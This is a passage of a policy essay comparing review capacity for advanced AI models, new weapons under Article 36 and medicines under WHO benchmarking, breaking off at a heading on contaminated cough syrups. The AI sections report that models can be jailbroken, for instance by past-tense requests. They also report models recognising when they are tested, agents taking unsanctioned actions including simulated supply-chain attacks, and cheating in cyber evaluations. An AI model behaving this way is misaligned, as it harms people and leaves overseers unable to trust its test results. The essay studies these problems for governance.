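# Unequal capacity to conduct pre-deployment reviews and what it means for AI governance

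## What does it take to review something before it is used?

A pre-deployment review examines a product before it goes into use and ends in a decision about whether people may use it, and on what conditions. Military lawyers review new weapons, and drug regulators review new medicines. More recently, a few governments have begun to do something similar with advanced AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, together with the tools their developers give them. Many schemes for governing AI assume a competent reviewer, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the ability to run rigorous outside evaluations concentrated in "a handful of well-resourced organisations". Similar gaps in capacity have existed for decades in weapons law, drug regulation and nuclear verification.

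Developers also test products during development, to improve them while they are still easy to change, and monitor them after release, to detect harms that have already reached people. A review comes between the two, when a product can still be refused without much disruption. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model is running inside hospitals and banks, fixing it disrupts the work that depends on it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, follows the same division. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it involves lighter evaluations at trigger points early on, a full assessment of systemic risk before the model goes on the market, and monitoring from then on.

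The line between before and after use is less firm for AI than for a pill, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can be accurate when it is reached and misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

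### The six parts of review capacity

Review capacity is what a reviewer needs to reach a sound verdict and act on it. It has six parts: a legal mandate, access to the product and its data, skilled staff, equipment (for AI, largely computing power), time, and authority to act on the verdict.

A mandate gives a reviewer the right to examine a product without the maker's consent. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article from about mid-2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of the EU's AI Office, which can request information from developers, impose sanctions and rely on legal guarantees of access to models. Bodies elsewhere do not always have such guarantees. In the United States, review is voluntary, so a company that agrees to it can later withdraw. By May 2026, every major American developer had agreed to government evaluations of its unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's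 *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the internal workings in full. Each level of deeper access makes it less likely that a dangerous ability stays hidden. Testers also need information about the training data, the planned deployment, the developer's own test results and the protections in place. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AI Security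 Institute, then the AI Safety Institute, also asked for a "helpful-only" version of each model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testers learn very little about a model's abilities if it only refuses their requests.

A review team needs expertise beyond machine learning. AISI uses subject experts to write the marking schemes for its question sets and to probe models by hand. Such experts are expensive. Government bodies that test these systems, generally called AI institutes, pay public salaries but compete with AI companies for staff. *AI Safety Institutes* recounts that the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it hoped to hire.

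Equipment is very unevenly spread across countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a study that located 75 percent of the world's GPU clusters in the United States. GPUs are the chips that run large models. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. Reviewers also need somewhere safe to test. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its test environment.

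Time is often the scarcest resource in a review. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can seldom design new tests or re-run failed ones. AISI tries to make up for this by writing its methods and a draft of its report before it receives the model.

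Authority is the power to enforce a review's verdict by refusing the product, attaching conditions or ordering a delay. Without it, a reviewer can only advise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from September 2026 that would give the US government this kind of power over AI.

A reviewer that meets five of the six requirements can still fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country's AI institute must approve any advanced AI system before the country's utilities may buy it. The law obliges the developer to submit the system, and the institute has twenty experienced testers, white-box access, six weeks and the power to say no. But it lacks computing power, so it keeps every test run short. In a simulated attack on an electricity company's network, the model repeatedly uses up its computing allowance at step nine of thirty. The institute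 reports that the model cannot complete such an attack and approves the system. A year later, somebody with a bigger budget lets the same model run ten times as long, and it reaches step thirty.

The mechanism in this story is real. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If the institute in the story had lacked authority instead, it would have found the danger but been unable to stop the sale, and everyone could have seen that failure. Shortages of access, staff, equipment or time are harder to notice because they can produce a wrong verdict that looks the same as a right one.

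### Four positions a state can be in

In a full review, a state's own body examines the product and the evidence and reaches its own verdict. A state that cannot supply all six parts can still start from another body's review and check parts of it, usually those where local conditions differ or where it has some reason for doubt. Dias gives an example from India, where caste is a common ground of discrimination but a standard English-language test of bias in AI models leaves it out. Local evaluators adapted that test instead of creating a new one. They went through its question templates by hand, removed or rewrote some and added others, had people check them for relevance, and translated them into seven Indian languages.

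A state can also rely entirely on another body's review and adopt its verdict. Reliance, whether partial or complete, means basing one's own decision on someone else's review while remaining responsible for the decision. The state therefore still needs some capacity to confirm that the product on sale is the one the other body examined and that the conditions attached to the approval can be met locally.

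The last position is to have no review at all. From outside, this can look like reliance, since the product may well have passed a review elsewhere, but nobody in the state has made a decision. A state can easily end up in this position with AI, because companies often deploy systems far from the jurisdiction where they built them. A state may also hold different positions for different products, for example by fully reviewing vaccines but not reviewing AI.

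### What a review of an advanced AI system involves

Much of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities, which could let the model help someone cause harm or cause harm by itself. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, assistance with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour among the areas its institute has tested. The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions and have a second AI model grade the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In agent tests, testers give the model tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model, either by following the steps of a set scenario or by starting from a broad goal such as making a lot of money. Human uplift studies, which compare how well people manage a task with the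 model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine, are the slowest method.

AISI described a tiered approach to testing in 2024. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying or surprising, reviewers spend one to two weeks on manual work and then, if needed, several weeks on full red-teaming and possibly human studies. AISI cautioned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone. It acknowledged that whether a clean result from them can replace heavier testing was an open question, so a reviewer with little money has to decide how far to rely on them without knowing the answer.

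Testers also try to get around the model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that keep it from giving harmful help it is able to give. Inputs that succeed are called "jailbreaks". The UK government said in December 2025, when it announced AISI's first trends report, that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's safety rules generally, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Since every system would have failed a simple pass/fail test, the useful result of this work is an estimate of how much effort an attacker would need.

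In a third kind of test, testers give the model a simulated job, ask it for nothing harmful, and watch for actions that its instructions do not permit. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. Unpermitted actions can also make capability test results unreliable. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read the record of what the model did as well as its score.

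The rest of the review consists of reading. A safety case, as Bengio and colleagues define it, sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to run in a given setting. The reviewer looks for a step that does not hold. In March 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of a document close to a safety case, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Working from an unredacted copy, METR reviewed the February 11 version and then a changed version that Anthropic sent on March 3. In May, METR (2026) published a second review, which covered the original and updated versions of Anthropic's argument about models that automate research and development. This kind of reading needs little computing power, but it does need experienced people and a developer willing to hand over what it leaves out of the public text.

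### What such a review can and cannot show

A review is most conclusive when it finds a problem. If testers get a model to complete an attack, they have shown that it can do so, at least under the test conditions. Developers can use such findings immediately. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

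A test that finds no problems is much weaker evidence than one that finds them. Bengio and colleagues stress that failing to identify risks does not imply that they are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. The testers may not have found everything the model can do, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. The test may also poorly reflect ordinary use. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Nobody can list in advance every way to misuse a general-purpose product. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training.

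Engineers in older safety-critical industries can often quantify a system's reliability and hold it to a threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet do this for an AI system's harmful behaviour. In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe, and later evidence gives little reason to disagree. Tests also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Developers mostly decide that for themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate those decisions before release. A reviewer can therefore be more confident in refusing an AI system than in clearing one, so a state that relies on another body's clearance is relying on the less certain of the two judgements.

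### Why compare weapons, medicines and nuclear material

Over decades, governments have reached different answers about who should review weapons, medicines and nuclear material. For weapons, the duty falls on each state alone. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war, requires every state party to review the legality of its own new weapons, but few do. For medicines, a national regulatory authority, the body that authorises and supervises medicines in a country, can draw on a review from elsewhere. The World Health Organization also runs its own assessment, called prequalification, which countries and buyers can use in place of a full national review. For nuclear material, states have given verification to an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its measures for checking that the material stays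 in peaceful use are called safeguards, but they are unrelated to safeguards such as filters on an AI model. They are not strictly a pre-deployment review, since inspectors keep returning to material already in use, and they still depend on an authority in each state to account for the material and report on it.

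## Why do so few states review new weapons when the law requires it?

Article 36 obliges, in a single sentence, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A similar duty appeared as early as 1868 in the St Petersburg Declaration, by which states renounced small explosive projectiles (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The Protocol does not define its key terms. Lawyers generally take a weapon to be something that can injure people or damage objects. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a surveillance system that feeds data to the people choosing targets. A method is how forces use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing.

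When states negotiated the review requirement, some proposed a special international mechanism to judge whether new weapons were lawful, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The proposal received little support, and each state became responsible for reviewing its own weapons. Experts who met before the negotiations had discussed lasers, microwaves and the "automation of the battlefield", so governments had some idea of how technical reviews might become.

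### The three steps of a review

In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2015) divides the legal assessment into three steps. The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary law (unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding) already bans or restricts that kind of weapon. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers fail this step.

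If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules of the law of war. These outlaw weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Soldiers normally apply the rules on individual attacks themselves, so if a weapon picks its own targets, the reviewer also has to ask whether it can distinguish lawful targets from civilians, whether it can avoid attacks that would do excessive civilian harm for the military advantage gained, and whether the people using it can still take precautions.

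If no treaty or customary rule gives an answer, the reviewer's last step is to consider the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can fail on this ground alone. Buchan thinks state practice does not support such a test and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The American procedure leaves the clause out and covers only specific bans, superfluous injury and indiscriminate effects. The disagreement hardly matters for most weapons, but it could determine whether a machine that decides by itself whom to kill passes review.

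A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and attacks targets by itself. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse, so their task is narrower than reviewing a general-purpose AI model.

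Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review, so a standing committee, a temporary group or a single defence official may do it. Whoever does it must know international law well beyond the law of war, and have enough technical understanding to question engineers and doctors about their results. Boulanin lists three kinds of evidence: the manufacturer's documents on how the weapon performs, the armed forces' account of how they intend to use it, and reports from independent operational, medical and technical tests.

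The duty to review a weapon starts when a state begins to study it, although an early review can be light. In the United States, military lawyers do an initial review before formal development and a final one before the government awards the first production contract. If the weapon later changes significantly, they must review it again.

### Two national procedures

In 2017, SIPRI published a compendium of review procedures in nine countries: Sweden, Norway, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and New Zealand. It relied on governments' own answers to a questionnaire. Sweden and Switzerland are useful to compare because both are fairly small but have given their reviewers very different positions. Boulanin (2015) described both.

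Sweden set up its Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects in 1974, three years before the Protocol. The government chooses the members, who include lawyers, doctors, soldiers and weapons engineers, but the delegation is independent. The armed forces, the defence procurement agency and other bodies must report all their weapon projects to it, and it carries out two or three reviews a year. It relies on test results from the agency that wants the weapon and does no testing itself, but it can ask for more results if those supplied seem unscientific or unclear. Its decisions are not binding. When it finds a project unlawful, it urges the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use, and the agency can appeal to the government.

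Switzerland gives the task to the Law of Armed Conflict Section of its defence ministry, so the reviewers work for the organisation that wants to buy the weapon. They have more power than the Swedish reviewers, because the ministry cannot make a final decision to buy a weapon without confirmation that it complies with international law. Switzerland also runs its own tests where it considers them necessary. Of the six parts of review capacity, the Swedish reviewers chiefly lack authority and equipment, while the Swiss reviewers have both but are less independent.

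### How many states conduct reviews

Boulanin wrote in 2015 that 12 to 15 of the 174 parties to the Protocol, or 7 to 9 percent, were "known to have" a review mechanism, but he did not list them. The figure now cited is "fewer than 20". Buchan repeated it in 2026, but he took it from a 2019 post by Patrick Griffiths on The Strategist, an Australian policy blog, not from SIPRI.

Boulanin counted only parties to the Protocol that had a review mechanism, whereas Griffiths counted all countries that conduct reviews. The United States and Israel review weapons but have not joined the Protocol. Adding them to Boulanin's figure gives 14 to 17, so the two estimates are consistent.

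Public documents identify about a dozen states with a review process. Besides the nine countries in the compendium, Australia published a guide to its reviews in 2024, Denmark's military manual requires them, and Israel has told other governments that it conducts them. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states discussed their review processes at a forum in 2015. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja sums up the record of Article 36 as one of "poor implementation".

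Nobody knows exactly how many states review new weapons. Article 36 (2016), a non-governmental organisation named after the provision, notes that states do not have to disclose their reviews and that no international body checks compliance. According to the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross, other parties can ask a state about its internal procedures, but this does not give them access to the reviews themselves. The United States classifies its records, which contain military and commercial secrets. A government could therefore review every weapon it buys without appearing in any count, while another with an impressive procedure on paper may seldom use it. The true number of states that carry out serious reviews could be higher or lower than the published one, though it could approach 174 only if a great many states were conducting undisclosed reviews.

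The low number of states conducting reviews also affects which states have a duty to conduct them. Some lawyers argue that Article 36 has become customary law and so binds states that never joined the Protocol. Buchan sees two obstacles to this argument. Most parties probably do not comply, and neither of the two non-parties that conduct reviews accepts that customary law obliges it to. The United States conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions, which commit states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. On his reading, every state must review a weapon before sending it into battle, but not while studying or developing it, and the review need only test the weapon against the law of war.

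### Lack of means, lack of will and lack of oversight

Boulanin suggests that some governments do not know about the duty or misunderstand it, while others say they lack money, lawyers, training or technical expertise. This lack of resources is a plausible explanation when the weapons are complicated. To evaluate a weapon with automatic target recognition, testers have to examine the sensors, then the software, which may run to millions of lines, then the whole system, and then what happens when a satellite or radar it depends on stops working. In 2015 Boulanin judged that only a limited number of states could afford such assessments on their own.

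A lack of resources explains only part of the gap. A legal review of a new rifle or mortar takes a competent lawyer, some documents and advice from a few specialists, and it is hard to believe that some 150 governments cannot find these. Switzerland, a wealthy country, did not review its weapons systematically until 2007.

Some governments are reluctant to review new weapons. At a panel reported by the ICRC, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of the Russian Association of International Law said some states argue that legal reviews might compromise their arms exports. He thought reviews were in these states' interest too, because reviews build confidence. A defence ministry may also not want to hear, after years of spending, that it cannot lawfully use what it has bought.

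Such reluctance has few consequences because there is no oversight. A state that ignores Article 36 is not inspected or penalized, and other states would struggle to show that it had ignored it. There are also no agreed international standards for a review, so a state can decide that a very thin one is enough. Buchan reports that secrecy has made some observers doubt whether states perform reviews rigorously, or at all.

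It is uncertain how much each cause contributes. Boulanin offered his list of causes as possibilities and called for work to identify why states do not conduct reviews. The right remedy depends on the cause, since training and shared test ranges will do little for a government that would rather not know what a review would find.

### When the seller has already reviewed the weapon

Boulanin adds that another reason may be that states without an arms industry trust the countries that sell them weapons to have settled the legal question. The law does not allow this. According to the ICRC's guide, which Buchan quotes, the buyer "cannot simply rely" on the seller's view or on another state's evaluation. Britain conducts its own review even when it buys equipment that another country has reviewed and its forces already use. Article 36 has no equivalent of the formal arrangements that let drug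 regulators rely on one another's work.

A hypothetical purchase shows why the rule is sensible but hard to follow. Suppose a state buys forty loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they recognise a target and then dive onto it. The seller's government has reviewed and approved them, but its report is classified. The buyer has two military lawyers, a sales brochure and no test range. The lawyers can establish that no treaty bans the munition and that its warhead is of an ordinary type, but not how well it distinguishes an armoured vehicle from a lorry.

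A targeting system might recognise 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mistake 1 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. In a test on a desert range with ten vehicles of each kind, it would most likely misidentify no civilian vehicles. On a trunk road with ten armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it would misidentify about twenty civilian vehicles, twice the number of real targets. The seller's approval might therefore be sound for the desert but worthless for the road. The seller may also have joined fewer treaties than the buyer, so its review may not cover all of the buyer's legal obligations.

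The lawyers cannot do even this simple sum without the two error rates. They can demand the data as a condition of the purchase, which has some chance of working because the United States can pass on some information from a review when it exports a system. They can restrict the munition to places without civilian traffic or advise against buying it. If they just adopt the seller's verdict, their state is in much the same position as one with no review.

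### What AI adds

Goussac and Liivoja point out that a legal review depends on foreseeing what a weapon will do in its normal or expected use. Machine learning often makes this impossible. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network produces a given output, so a good test record may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement". A system trained on limited or biased data may behave differently in an unfamiliar place. An enemy can also try to deceive the system, for instance by altering the look of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle.

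Testing methods have lagged behind the weapons for some time. Boulanin cites a 2011 report in which the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but had methods to certify only those with fairly low autonomy. Even a good test gives the reviewer a percentage, and there is no agreed pass mark. Whether recognising the right target 80 percent of the time is enough depends on the target, the surroundings and the effect of a mistake.

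AI systems also change after approval. Developers update them constantly, and Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some of them to buying a service. Reviews held at fixed points before a purchase are poorly suited to such systems. Lawyers disagree about the remedy. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, while Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change. On his view, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. His rule requires much less reviewing, so a small state could follow it with a committee that meets occasionally. It works less well for a system that keeps learning in use, because the system's behaviour can shift without anyone deciding to change it.

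Much of the evidence belongs to companies. The developer may hold extensive performance data that a reviewer could use, but Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets make it harder to share. The United States sends a military adviser to the manufacturer to make sure its tests meet the agreed standard. A country that buys a few dozen units is in a weaker position to insist on that.

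AI also increases the number of things to review. Buchan argues that software that only advises on targets falls under Article 36. His examples include Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, with people making the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its decision to review such software would depend more on whether the software counts as part of one.

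Given this uncertainty, Buchan would put the burden of proof on the technical experts. If they cannot satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer should impose strict conditions, such as use only for defence, in stable surroundings or under direct human control. If no such condition would be adequate, the state should not deploy the system.

### How modest can an adequate review be?

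A small state can review new weapons without copying the Pentagon's programme. W. Hays Parks, a specialist whom both Boulanin and Buchan quote, held that establishing and maintaining a review programme matters more than its form. Few countries introduce many new weapons in a year, and most purchases resemble something that lawyers have examined before. In the United States, when a similar weapon is already on file, one lawyer may do the review alone and often finishes sooner. Reviewers can also partly make up for missing evidence by setting conditions on a weapon's use, such as forbidding it in towns if they cannot find out how it performs there.

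This is a good reply for rifles, artillery and most vehicles, and it removes much of the excuse for having no procedure. It is less convincing for weapons with AI, because to write a sensible condition the reviewer needs to know roughly where the system starts to fail, and that takes testing. Buchan doubts, for similar reasons, that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could review a complex AI system properly.

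States that want to start reviewing weapons can get help with the legal side. The ICRC published a guide in 2006 on which weapons to review, what evidence to seek and how to organise the reviewing body. In 2025, Goussac, Liivoja and four colleagues were preparing good practices. The HADR Institute, a training provider, sells a $1,250 online course on Article 36 reviews that includes an example review report. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises an expert meeting that the Australian government convened in Geneva, the third in a series. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops during the 2026 talks in Geneva, where delegates worked through realistic combat scenarios and the legal questions they raise.

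Such meetings do not always reach the states that need them most. The six governments at SIPRI's 2015 seminar were France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Courses and guides also do not give states a place to test weapons. Boulanin proposed that military allies cooperate on testing and that reviewers use computer simulation more, but he expected governments to hesitate to disclose sensitive technical details, or test results that might expose them to liability.

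### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The *Rolling text* (2025), a late-2025 working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts that handles the subject (GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

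Legal reviews stayed in the text, but the negotiators were wary of anything that resembled a new obligation. On 3 September the chair dropped a disputed paragraph. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Armenia welcomed that the draft still included legal reviews but regretted that it did not cover transfers of autonomous weapons between countries, which is when importing states most need help.

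Paragraph 37 covers the reviews. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, stated how it understood that paragraph, according to another United Nations transcript. It read the word "must", there and in several other paragraphs, as reflecting existing obligations and applying to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It also said that its consent did not mean it accepted these formulations as customary law. On this reading, paragraph 37 adds no duty for states outside the Protocol and only repeats one that most parties to it appear to neglect. Turkey added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, which a reviewer in an importing state may need.

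In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision fell to the Convention's Review Conference in November. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

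That majority did not prevail. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the wording weakened over the final night. A proposal to negotiate a protocol became one to negotiate "an instrument", and Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate". By the morning of 21 November, the conference had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). In the meantime, each state remains the only judge of its own autonomous weapons.

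## How unequal are the world's drug regulators, and what does the gap cost?

Few states review their own weapons, but every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has at least some elements of a system for regulating medicines. These systems vary widely in quality, and WHO has been assessing them since 1997, first for vaccines and later for other products. Patients depend on regulators because, as WHO points out, neither they nor health workers can usually judge a medicine's quality themselves.

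### What a regulator does before a medicine goes on sale

Suppose a company wants to sell a new malaria tablet in a country. If it plans to test the tablet on patients there, the national regulatory authority first checks whether the trial plan protects the participants and can answer the scientific question. After the trials, the company submits a dossier with the results, formula, manufacturing process and proposed label. Assessors use the dossier to judge whether the tablet is safe and effective and whether the company can make it to a consistent quality. Inspectors visit the factory to check whether it meets accepted standards, and a laboratory can test samples. The authority also licenses the businesses that will make, import and sell the tablet.

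These tasks cover five of the eight regulatory functions described in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020). Two others, watching for side effects and searching the market for substandard and falsified products, continue after the sale. The eighth is lot release, an official check on each batch, but it applies only to certain products such as vaccines. The safety of a batch of cough syrup therefore depends mainly on the manufacturer's own tests.

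### How WHO grades regulators

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool divides these functions, and the legal and administrative framework around them, into 268 sub-indicators. One covers the legal power to speed up an approval in an emergency, and another the sampling of medicines at different points in the supply chain. Assessors rate each sub-indicator as not implemented, in progress, partially implemented or fully implemented, and the ratings determine a maturity level from 1 to 4. A country at level 1 has some elements of a regulatory system, and a country at level 2 performs the essential functions only in part. A level 3 system is "stable, well-functioning and integrated", and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving.

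The weakest function sets the overall level, so an authority with seven functions at level 3 and one at level 2 gets a 2. This makes sense for patients, since reviewing a dossier carefully is of limited use if nobody inspects the factory. But a low level can describe either an authority that barely works or one with a single serious gap.

A drug regulator first scores itself and uploads evidence, which WHO staff check. If the country wants a formal grade, a WHO-led team of international assessors then repeats the assessment and helps draw up a plan to close the gaps. WHO confirms the grade only after the regulator carries out all the critical recommendations.

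Level 3 is WHO's minimum target for most countries. It also has commercial value, because a vaccine manufacturer can apply for WHO prequalification only if its home authority is at level 3 or 4. Countries earn levels for particular types of product. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, for example, records level 3 for medicines in Tanzania and for vaccines in Viet Nam.

### How many countries have a mature regulator?

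Around 70 percent of countries have weak or inadequate systems for evaluating and authorising medical products, according to WHO (2025). Older figures are similar. *WHO Lays Out Five-Year Regulatory Action Plan* (Brennan, 2019) reported that 30 percent of authorities could regulate effectively in 2018. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues (2020) placed 50 of WHO's 194 member states (26 percent) at levels 3 and 4, 45 at level 2 and 99 at level 1.

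The differences between these figures are too small to show a trend, because many of the levels are estimates. Only 26 countries had gone through formal benchmarking by the end of 2019. For the others, WHO used older assessments or the authority's status as a "stringent" regulator, which Canada, Japan and Britain held.

WHO also publishes a narrower list of authorities that have reached levels 3 and 4 under the benchmarking tool. The current edition, *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026), is dated 24 August. *Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation* (Alfonso, N’Jambong and colleagues, 2024) counts thirteen states that had qualified by about the end of 2023.

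*What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe* (Manyasi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Zimbabwe became the first African country, and the fourth in the world, to reach level 4. *Regulatory Spotlight*, a blog post by the consultancy Sathguru, lists the other three as Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. WHO has long accepted some wealthy countries' regulators as mature without benchmarking them, so level 4 does not put Zimbabwe's regulator ahead of Canada's or Japan's.

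Africa has changed the most. Tanzania was the first country on the continent to reach level 3, in December 2018. Ghana followed in 2020, and Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt in 2022, according to The Herald's *Zimbabwe makes strides in medicine regulation*. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, according to a WHO press release on WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation* reports that moving from level 1 to level 3 took Ghana six years and Zimbabwe three.

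Most African countries are still far from the target. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) covers the 47 countries of its African Region, which does not include Egypt. In July 2025, seven had authorities at level 3, one was at level 2 and 37 were at level 1, while WHO had no data for two. Ethiopia and Mozambique have since reached level 3, so the region now has nine authorities at level 3 or above.

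According to the same report, up to 46 of the 47 countries can assess the quality of a medical product before approving it, but only 25 regularly check all the kinds of product already on the market. Many African regulators can therefore assess an application but would struggle to find out whether the medicine on sale matches it.

### What the weaker authorities lack

Two studies used the benchmarking tool to examine regulators in more detail than their levels provide. The first, *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness* (Khadem Broojerdi, Alfonso and colleagues, 2021), examined how ready 84 states were to approve medical products during a health emergency. All but four were low- or middle-income, and together the 84 held 71 percent of the world's population. The researchers, all from WHO, chose the ten sub-indicators most relevant to emergencies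 and counted how many each state had fully implemented between 2016 and 2020.

Ten states had fully implemented all ten, 34 had implemented at least half, and 20 had implemented none. States found passing a law the easiest part. Fifty had legal provisions for fast-tracking an approval, but only 23 had written criteria for when to depart from routine procedures in a crisis. Using other regulators' work could ease a shortage of staff, but only 42 states had full legal provisions for doing so when they authorise a medicine, and only 19 had them for decisions about clinical trials.

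The second study, by Alfonso and colleagues, covered ten authorities in Central and West Africa that scored themselves in 2020 and 2021. All ten were at level 1 or 2. A medicines regulator has to satisfy 196 sub-indicators to reach level 3. Of these, 152 were fully implemented by at most half of the authorities. These common gaps ranged from missing laws on falsified medicines to having no system for recalling a bad batch.

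The researchers also estimated what it would cost to close the gaps. The ten national plans contained 1,603 recommendations costing $60 million in total, two-thirds of it for equipment, recruitment and infrastructure. They argued that $20 million would help bring all ten countries to level 3, but this figure leaves out those three items, which a regulator can hardly do without. The $60 million is probably too low as well, because eight of the ten countries had no estimates for equipment, recruitment and infrastructure. If the $40 million belongs to the other two countries and the eight need as much on average, these items alone would cost about $200 million across all ten. The estimates also exclude the authorities' operating costs while they carry out the plans. Senegal, one of the ten, had nevertheless reached level 3 by 2025.

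### Contaminated cough syrups

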